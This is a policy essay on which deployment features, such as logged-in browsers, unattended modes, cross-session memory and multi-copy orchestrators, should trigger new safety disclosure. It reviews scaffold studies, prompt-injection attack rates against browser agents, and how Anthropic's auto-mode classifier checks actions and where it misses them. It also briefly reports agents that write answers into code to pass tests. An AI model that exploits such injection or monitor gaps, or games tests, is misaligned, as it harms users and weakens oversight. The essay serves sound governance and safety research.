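# Which deployment features, not only model releases, should trigger safety disclosure

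## Models, deployed systems and safety documents

Companies that develop advanced AI usually publish a safety document when they release a new model. It describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they put in place. Between releases, they keep changing the products that people use. They connect the model to a web browser, let it work for hours without supervision, or have it remember earlier conversations. These changes can alter what a product does and what can go wrong with it, even though the model stays the same. The policy question is which of these changes should require a company to document risk again.

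Suppose a company tests a new model in January as a chatbot and publishes its findings. In March it adds a browser that works inside the user's own accounts, already logged in to email, shops and a bank. In May it adds an unattended mode, in which the product keeps working without asking anyone's permission. The model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, are the same in all three months. The January document is still accurate, but a person who switches on the May mode would want to know whether a hostile web page can trick the product into forwarding private email, or how often it buys things nobody wanted. The January testers couldn't find out, because they had no browser to test.

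### Models, scaffolds and systems

Whether the January document still covers the product depends partly on what counts as part of the model, which regulators and researchers define differently. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model, but many of the model definitions described a model only as part of a system. They propose defining a model narrowly, as trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture needed to run them. Under their proposal, a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

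On that test, the model does not include the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything. It also does not include a database that the product searches for relevant documents, the March browser or the May mode. The classification is less clear for adapters, which are small sets of extra trained weights that developers attach to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Sun and colleagues count an adapter as part of the model, so a company that ships a feature with one has changed the model even if it never changed the original network. Output filters may or may not be part of the model, depending on whether they contain trained parameters of their own.

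An agent is a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision. Most of what separates it from a chatbot is the scaffold, the software around a model that prompts it repeatedly, plans, calls tools and coordinates copies of the model. Some authors call this the "harness". *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) writes the system as S = (M, H, E), for model, harness and environment, and describes its operation as a loop. The harness gathers an observation from the environment, such as the text of a web page, and passes it to the model along with the history so far. The model returns text and sometimes a request for an action, such as clicking "Send", which it cannot carry out itself. The harness checks the request against its permissions and, if they allow it, carries it out. The environment changes, and the next round starts from the new state.

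One model can therefore carry different risks in different harnesses. A model without permission to write files cannot damage them, however badly it reasons. Bisconti and colleagues tested this with a benchmark in which an agent does harmless office work for several turns and then receives a risky instruction. They counted a failure only when the agent left a file in an unsafe state. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 20.5% of cases in their own minimal harness and in 24.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a small difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 failed in only 3.8% of cases when it ran through OpenAI's Codex, but it also did less of the legitimate work there, which explains part of the low failure rate. The effect of a harness seems to depend on the model, and a company cannot infer it from tests in another setup.

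The deployed system is the model together with its scaffold, tools, memory, instructions, permissions and safeguards. A deployment feature is a lasting change to this system that leaves the model's weights unchanged. Pasting a long document into a conversation is not a deployment feature, because it affects only that conversation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that improve themselves, also distinguishes lasting updates to an agent's prompts, memory or other scaffolding from temporary changes in its working memory. Some of the agents it covers make lasting updates on their own, so a system may change without anyone at the company launching anything.

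### Capabilities and affordances

A product can do more with a browser than without one, even if the underlying model is the same. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) defines terms for this difference. An affordance is something that a system's surroundings let it do, such as browse the web, spend money or run code. The system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could obtain for itself from its present position. The paper gives the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Six-digit addition is a reachable capability for this system, but not a contextual one, because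 it can find an online calculator.

In these terms, a new affordance leaves absolute capabilities unchanged and enlarges the other two sets. The January model could already write a convincing instruction to a bank, and in March it became able to send one. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that companies should submit decisions that expand affordances to an audit, and they include changes to tools, scaffolding, guardrails and the number of users among these decisions.

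Good testing in January helps, but it does not remove the need for a new disclosure when the model later gains new tools. If testers had measured the model's absolute capabilities, no later affordance could surprise them. A company can try to do this by giving the model browsers and other tools in the laboratory long before customers have them. Testers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do elicitation. A January document that reported such tests would stay useful for longer than one that did not. But Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has an ability and cannot show that it lacks one. Tests done with the tools available in January therefore put only a loose bound on the risk the model poses with tools added in the summer.

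These terms also don't sort deployment features cleanly, because a single product update may change both what a system is able to do (its absolute capabilities) and what it has the opportunity to do (its affordances). A scaffold, for example, usually contains both programs and prompts. Sharkey and colleagues hold that the programs alter affordances while the prompts alter absolute capabilities, since a model can learn from what it reads. In their example, a system prompt contains the manual for hacking software, and the system may acquire a skill it did not have even though the weights are unchanged. They treat a database that feeds documents to the model in the same way.

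*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "capability" and "affordance" differently from Sharkey. It classes an agent's components and design as affordances but executing code as a capability. A company that lets its chatbot run code has therefore added a capability under that definition and an affordance under Sharkey's, and a rule that mentions only "new capabilities" would cover the change only under the first definition. Sharkey's usage suits the question of features better because it separates the unchanged network from its changed surroundings. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary means of complying with the EU AI Act, similarly has developers examine affordances as a source of risk alongside capabilities. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives access to tools as an example of an affordance, and CSET, a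 research centre at Georgetown University, gives the degree of human oversight.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader claim in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can properly pose a safety question without specifying where and how people will use the model. Their central example is a phishing email that urges its reader to open a link. The email looks like any other, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse all phishing requests only by refusing to write emails.

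The argument is mainly about misuse, and its authors think it applies "less strongly" to accidents and to prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in content that the system reads. They also make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. O'Keefe's position is more useful for the logged-in browser. Training can make a model better at ignoring a hostile web page, and a document about the model can report the improvement. But the harm done when that training fails depends on which accounts are open and who is watching, which are facts about the system.

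### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is a company's public report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. The name does not reliably indicate what the report covers. Sun and colleagues record that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the older name for Gemini 3 Pro, though its card describes safety filters that are part of the product. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), researchers who examined 30 leading agents found agent-specific system cards for only four.

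A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, under which the company will take certain safety or security measures if a system reaches a threshold the company set in advance. At least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Companies revise them often. *Published company policies*, an index kept by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026.

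The card reports what a company found when it last tested. The company can use the framework to commit to testing again. The framework's wording determines whether that commitment covers a feature change that leaves the model unchanged.

### Assessing, reporting and publishing

People who call for "disclosure" of a new feature often conflate three acts that a company can perform separately: assessing the change, by testing the new system and working through what might go wrong; reporting the results to a regulator; and publishing them. Before launching its May mode, the company in the example might spend a week running the product with approvals switched off, send the results to an authority in confidence, and publish nothing.

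Under the EU Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, user access or affordances, among other things. Adding a browser could plausibly trigger one of these evaluations. Developers also report their measures to the EU's AI Office, which handles these reports under the AI Act's confidentiality rules. A customer deciding whether to connect a bank account learns nothing from the evaluation or the report.

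Assessment, confidential reporting and publication also impose different burdens. An assessment takes staff time. A confidential report adds some legal exposure, and a public one may also show attackers where the product is weak. Arguments against compulsory publication therefore do not necessarily apply to compulsory testing, and a rule could sensibly require assessment after almost any change but publication after far fewer.

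Disclosure before launch rests on tests and forecasts, and gives outsiders a chance to object or prepare. Disclosure after launch can draw on what happened to real users, some of whom may already have come to harm. The EU Code includes both. Developers submit a report on each model before release and update it as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They also have between 2 and 15 days to notify the authorities of a serious incident, depending on its severity, according to the institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Before and after launch are harder to separate for features, because companies often give them to a small group first and widen access over weeks. Sharkey and colleagues would require an audit before each stage, in effect treating one launch as several.

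### Four example features

Four cases are enough to test any rule about features. Each is a change to a system whose weights stay the same.

Feature A is a browser that acts in the user's logged-in accounts. It reads pages, clicks and fills in forms with the user's authority, so it reads content written by strangers while it has access to private accounts. It asks for approval before consequential steps such as payments.

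Feature B is an unattended mode that removes those approval prompts. Autonomy modes set how much a system does before a person must approve, and this one allows the most. It adds no tools, so an inventory of tools would not change, but it removes a guardrail. Sharkey and colleagues mention requiring a system to ask a human before using money or running code as one way to limit affordances, so on their account B expands affordances just as A does.

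Feature C is memory across sessions, on by default. The system carries information from one conversation into later ones, even for users who never looked at the setting. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists the dangers as poisoned memories that change later behaviour, leaks of private information, and malicious content that enters through ordinary use and resurfaces in future sessions. It adds that the studies behind this list do not establish how common such failures are in deployed products. Memory is also awkward to test because it grows with every session. Sharkey and colleagues observe that an auditor can check a fixed database once but must keep checking one that grows during use.

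Feature D is an orchestrator, a scaffold that runs 50 copies of the model in parallel for a day, or 1,200 hours of machine work on one task. The result is a multi-agent system, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines as several interacting agents that may divide tasks and cooperate, adapt to one another or compete. The orchestrator increases the computing power used while the model runs and the chance that the copies do together what one could not do alone, although no single copy gains a tool or a permission.

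Some launches combine a new model with new deployment features. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent as "a new agentic model" and shipped it with a remote browser, a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive. A disclosure rule triggered by new weights would have covered this launch, so the accompanying safety document is weak evidence of what a company would publish if it added only the browser to an existing model.

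## How much scaffolds raise what an unchanged model can do

Feature D, the orchestrator, gives the model no new tool or permission, so the case for documenting it rests on how much more a model achieves with better software and longer runs. Measurements of this gain vary widely. A model can do far better in a competent scaffold than in a crude one, but swapping one competent scaffold for another often changes little. Extra computing power helps in many cases, though not reliably.

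### How a scaffold raises performance

The simplest thing a scaffold can do is let the model try again. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task 20% of the time, its attempts are independent, and the scaffold can reliably check whether an answer is right. If the scaffold allows five attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the system finds a right answer about 67% of the time without any change to the model.

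Both assumptions can fail. A model's attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose the model averages 20% because it solves a quarter of the tasks four times in five and never solves the rest. Five attempts then raise the success rate only to about 25%, and further attempts add almost nothing. A weak checker also reduces the gain. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones, and the scaffold submits the first answer that passes. Each attempt has a 20% chance of producing a right answer and a 20% chance (a quarter of 80%) of producing a wrong one that passes, so half of the submitted answers will be wrong, however many attempts the scaffold makes.

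Share of tasks solved, starting from a 20% success rate per attempt:

| Attempts | Independent attempts, reliable checker | Three quarters of tasks out of reach, reliable checker | Independent attempts, weak checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 25% | 46% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 25% | 50% |

Real coding agents are closer to the second case than the first. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the same model in the same scaffold twice on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects that an agent must fix. At the median, only 13% of the tasks changed between pass and fail. About half of such changes would be from fail to pass, so a second attempt with a perfect checker would add only six or seven percentage points.

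Checkers are imperfect even in software, where automated tests can check answers quickly. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that the automated grader had passed, and they judged many not good enough to merge. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found agents that wrote plausible answers directly into their code to pass the tests. More attempts also create more chances for a wrong answer to pass the checker.

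A scaffold can also help within a single attempt. Tool calls let the model, for instance, run a program, read the error message and repair the code. In the transcripts that Kapoor and colleagues analysed, agents that recovered from a failed tool call or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, though some of that difference may be because their tasks were easier. Planning breaks a long job into steps so that the model doesn't lose track of the goal.

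Context management determines what the model sees at each step. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long job fills that space with old output. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to 20,480 tokens (word fragments). A scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled produced 72 complete solutions out of 169, compared with 43 for one that supplied the whole history. The limit was about a tenth of what Claude Haiku 4.5 can read, so most current products would probably gain less.

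A scaffold can also use more computing power on each answer by letting the model reason for longer or take more steps. But in 21 of the 36 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made, a higher reasoning setting produced equal or lower accuracy.

Scaffolds that run parallel copies of a model can combine several of these methods. Triframe, which METR uses for testing, is one example. Before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. Because the raters have the same weights as the copies they rate, they may miss the same errors.

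### An early estimate in units of training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such improvements on a common scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. A model trained with computing power C is tested with the enhancement, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model would need to reach the same score without it. The gain is C′ divided by C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raises the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would.

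Davidson and colleagues' clearest scaffold example is LATS, an agent that explores possible actions as a branching tree, tests the code it writes and reflects on its failures. On a coding benchmark, GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with simple prompting. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved performance by more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

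These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Many of the enhancements involved fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that changes the weights, so they would not count as deployment features here. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The measure does not work when the bare model cannot do the task at all, as with operating laboratory equipment. Some of what scaffolds once added is also now part of the model. Prompting a model to think step by step had a gain of about 9 on some tests in 2023, but current reasoning models do this without a special prompt.

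Their policy suggestion, a "safety buffer", has held up better. Under it, a company applies protective measures before its model reaches a dangerous level of capability, because someone may later find an enhancement that raises the model to that level.

### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

The strongest evidence comes from running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor and colleagues) did this with 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On three of the benchmarks, it compared scaffolds built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Results from the third, an airline customer-service test, were unusable because the specialised scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.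 On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI models in another.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that, after allowing for price and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, though this comparison depends heavily on the one general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which uses a later version of the data with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, notes that many combinations are missing, so the effects of model, scaffold and benchmark can be only partly separated.

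Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores on its own tests rose "significantly" after a February 2026 upgrade. But the upgrade changed the scaffold, the software environment and the token limits together, so the scaffold's effect can't be isolated. According to the software vendor Future AGI, Epoch found in June 2025 that a good scaffold could lift performance by up to 20%. In one case, a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

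The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a larger gap in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares the best available agent on SWE-bench with the best model in a minimal scaffold. The gap peaked in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and later showed signs of narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold developers had not yet caught up with the newest models. The comparison also tracks the best system of each kind over time, so the agent and the minimal scaffold may not always use the same underlying model.

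In February 2026, METR compared scaffolds while keeping the model fixed and found no clear gain. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, and it ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a human expert would need. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to gauge the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed its result.

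The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage, because their makers design them for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. But other tests had similar results. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. No scaffold consistently performed best, and changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as repeating a run unchanged. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

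Averages can hide large effects for particular models or kinds of task. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with one model and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with another. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared each developer's own scaffold with a neutral one on 80 private tasks. The average difference was 1.25 points for both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in opposite directions. With Opus, however, Anthropic's scaffold was 9 points worse on repairs to existing software and almost 24 points better on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the finding needs replication.

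Cost varies more than accuracy. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds and found that pass rates were within 8 points of each other, but tokens used per solved task differed fortyfold. A cheaper scaffold matters for risk as well as budgets because the same money pays for more attempts.

The large and small effects come from different kinds of comparison. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Most of the null results come from scaffolds that already work well. Liu and Han also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who tested 35 consecutive releases of one coding scaffold and found no significant improvement in its score, although token use nearly doubled. Giving a chatbot its first working agent scaffold may therefore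 change a great deal, while shipping the next version of an existing scaffold usually changes much less. A company may struggle to distinguish that smaller change from chance, since ten repeats of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by as much as 6 points.

### From coding tests to dangerous capabilities

Most of these results are about ordinary programming. Safety documents focus more on whether a model can help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, and there is less evidence on how scaffolds affect those abilities.

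Gains from better scaffolds seem to carry over to cyberattacks. AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, including its instructions, command-line tool and handling of long tasks. The model's score on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before. A company that had tested the same model with the earlier scaffold would have underestimated what it could do.

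Giving a model more computing power has a similar effect. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues warn that a low score at a single tight budget may reflect the test rather than the model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that more computing time raised success rates by up to 25% in AISI's tests across seven benchmarks, with especially large gains in cybersecurity and software.

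Cyber tasks suit repeated attempts because an attack on a test machine either works or fails, so the scaffold can reliably check each one. Against a real target, however, failed attempts may alert the defenders. Checking is slow in biology because an agent can write a hundred laboratory protocols overnight, but finding out which ones work requires laboratory tests. AISI reported in late 2025 that models with search and bioinformatics tools could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA, from start to finish. The tools clearly helped with part of the task, but it is unknown how much a better scaffold would help with the rest.

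*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations on six models, which found that scaffolds had little effect on safety benchmark results once the question format stayed the same. This finding does not settle how much scaffolds raise capability, because a model may be equally likely to refuse a harmful request in two scaffolds and still be far more capable in one of them when it complies.

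### Whether stronger models gain less

Some results suggest that better models gain less from scaffolds, which would make disclosure of scaffold changes less important over time. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that, compared with a scaffold that offers only a command line, OpenAI's Codex added about 4 points for GPT-5.4, 12 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and 15 for the smallest version, nano. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every scaffold.

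Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, then tested this with three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, as predicted. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, gained at least as much from a better scaffold as the other two.

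The 28-point gap leaves out runs affected by a software fault at Anthropic's end, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. The weakest scaffold on the harder questions also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the results fit the idea that a scaffold adds little where a model already succeeds and more where the task is just beyond it. The Decoder's account of the AISI tests, in which newer models benefited more from larger computing budgets, is also consistent with this. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to find tasks near the limit of what a model can do, so it would be unwise to assume that scaffolds will stop mattering there.

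### When a scaffold change makes a product worse

Changes to a scaffold can also reduce performance, and a company may not notice. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the product look frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly lower performance, and a message in the product explained the change. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices.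 Anthropic fixed this on April 10. On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short, including a limit of 25 words between tool calls. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The API, through which other developers use the models, was unaffected. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the models "were not to blame". Someone who read only the documents about the models would have had no reason to expect a problem.

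The episode affected coding quality, not safety, but a fault like the memory bug could just as easily have dropped a safety instruction from the conversation. Small changes like these are hard to assess. The memory bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of testing and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the instruction about length passed weeks of internal tests. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will more gradually release changes that might reduce performance.

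### What this implies for feature D

Feature D goes well beyond the scaffolds in these comparisons. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes, and METR's largest budget was 32 million tokens. Extrapolating from tests of that size to 1,200 hours of machine work is risky.

The worked example suggests that the effect would be largest when the copies approach a problem in different ways and the system can recognise success. A model that rarely succeeds alone could then succeed most of the time. Searching software for a flaw fits these conditions fairly well. If the copies all make the same mistake, or nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, most of the extra work is wasted. A well-designed orchestrator can reduce duplication by giving each copy a different part of the job. But the benefit also depends on the model. On Starace's harder questions, a scaffold with separate planning, acting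 and rating roles clearly helped the Claude models, while the gains for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

A company launching feature D should therefore repeat its dangerous-capability tests with the orchestrator, using the budget customers will have, and rerun the old configuration for comparison. In October 2024, AISI similarly listed significant new product features and the release of new agent frameworks by third parties among the occasions for retesting a system.

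The second item on AISI's list complicates the case for treating D's launch as the trigger. A customer with API access to the model could have built a rough version of the orchestrator in February. If the January tests already used a strong scaffold and a large budget, the company may need only a short check when it launches D.

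## How tools, autonomy modes and memory add risk

A deployment feature can make a product more dangerous even when the model does no better on any capability test, because the same error can do more damage. Suppose a model obeys one in every hundred hostile instructions it reads. In a chatbot, obeying one usually produces an odd or misleading answer, but in a browser logged in to the user's accounts, it can delete all the user's email.

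Features can add risk in five ways: by widening what the system can reach, exposing it to more hostile content, reducing human checking, carrying the effects of one session into later ones, or changing the instructions and safeguards around the model. The logged-in browser (feature A) widens the system's reach and exposes it to more hostile content. The unattended mode (feature B) reduces checking, and memory (feature C) carries effects into later sessions. Feature D mainly raises capability, but its 50 copies working for a day also take far more actions than anyone can review.

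### Browsers and hostile content

In a November 2025 post on prompt injection, Anthropic gave two reasons why browsers are hard to defend. Any page, advertisement, embedded document or script may contain hostile instructions, and an agent that follows them can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. A chatbot that reads only what its user types has little exposure to such instructions and can take almost none of these actions.

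Anthropic had published attack rates that August, when it began testing a Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking for confirmation. The safeguards, which included revised instructions and blocks on some categories of website, reduced the success rate to 11.2%. On another set of four browser-specific attack types, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero.

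Anthropic ran all of these tests in an autonomous mode that kept only some checks for highly sensitive actions. The 11.2% figure therefore reflects both the browser and much of feature B, and a user who carefully approved each step might have stopped some of the attacks. Willison (2025) doubted this would help much in practice because he thought it unreasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about such risks.

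By 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without extra safeguards, so the company replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the results, counting only attacks that reached the model because an agent sometimes never opens the page that contains one.

| Model | Safeguards around the model | Attacks that succeeded |
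|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None added | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None added | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | Current | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 came from the model, which supports tying documents to model releases. The current safeguards then removed what was left. The fall from 23.6% in 2025 to 0.3% in 2026 is not a trend, because the attacks, the models and the counting method all changed. The second row of the table is a better guide to how such figures go out of date. The best safeguards available in November 2025 made almost no difference against the attacks of 2026. A company's published rate can therefore become too optimistic even if its browser has not changed.

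The number of successful attacks depends on exposure as well as the success rate. Suppose a million people use a browser agent that reads 100 pages a day for each of them, and one page in 100,000 carries an attack. The agents then encounter 1,000 attacks a day. At a success rate of 0.3%, three succeed, and at 11.2%, 112 do. Nobody has published good figures for how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use, so the real number could be much higher or lower. Severity matters as much as the rate, and Anthropic reports that the successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

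### Autonomy modes and approval prompts

Since the general release of Claude in Chrome, Claude acts in the browser by default without asking the user each time. Instead, an automated classifier checks each action against the user's request. Anthropic calls this auto mode. It had made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and it announced the same default for most other Claude apps in October.

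Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the mechanism at its launch in March 2026. A probe scans files, web pages and other tool results for prompt injection before the model reads them. When the model proposes an action that could do real damage, a fast filter flags it if it looks risky, and a slower classifier reasons about flagged actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the model's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

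The case for replacing human approval starts with how often users grant it. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. This does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of proposed actions if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so at least some of them read what they are asked to approve when it seems worth their time.

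Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic measured how often people catch dangerous actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

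Auto mode also caught nearly everything the testers caught. They stopped only six commands that it let through, so adding human approval to auto mode would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110. The testers worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. People guarding their own production database would probably do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do several times better to match the classifier on commands like these.

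The classifier's own error rate depends heavily on the test.

| Actions tested | Share auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside (March 2026) | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what an Anthropic employee had authorised (March 2026) | 17% |
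| 128 ambiguous requests to change software infrastructure | 81% |

The 81% comes from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Anthropic's review of the classifier's mistakes found that it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly authorised overwriting the project's history. The stress test used ambiguous requests like this, so the 81% is less surprising than it looks. Machine Heart also reports that many risky changes never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project.

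The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for everyday work, because those actions came from real sessions. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but arguably worse for people who had been reviewing every action carefully.

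Both groups exist. According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely. The effect of a new default on total risk therefore depends on who switches to it, what they used before, and how much more work they hand over. In the tester study, people's miss rate for dangerous commands was about eight times auto mode's, so unattended agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions to cancel the benefit. An increase that large seems unlikely for a developer who only stops clicking "approve", but less so for one who starts leaving several agents running overnight.

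Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment in direction, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions.

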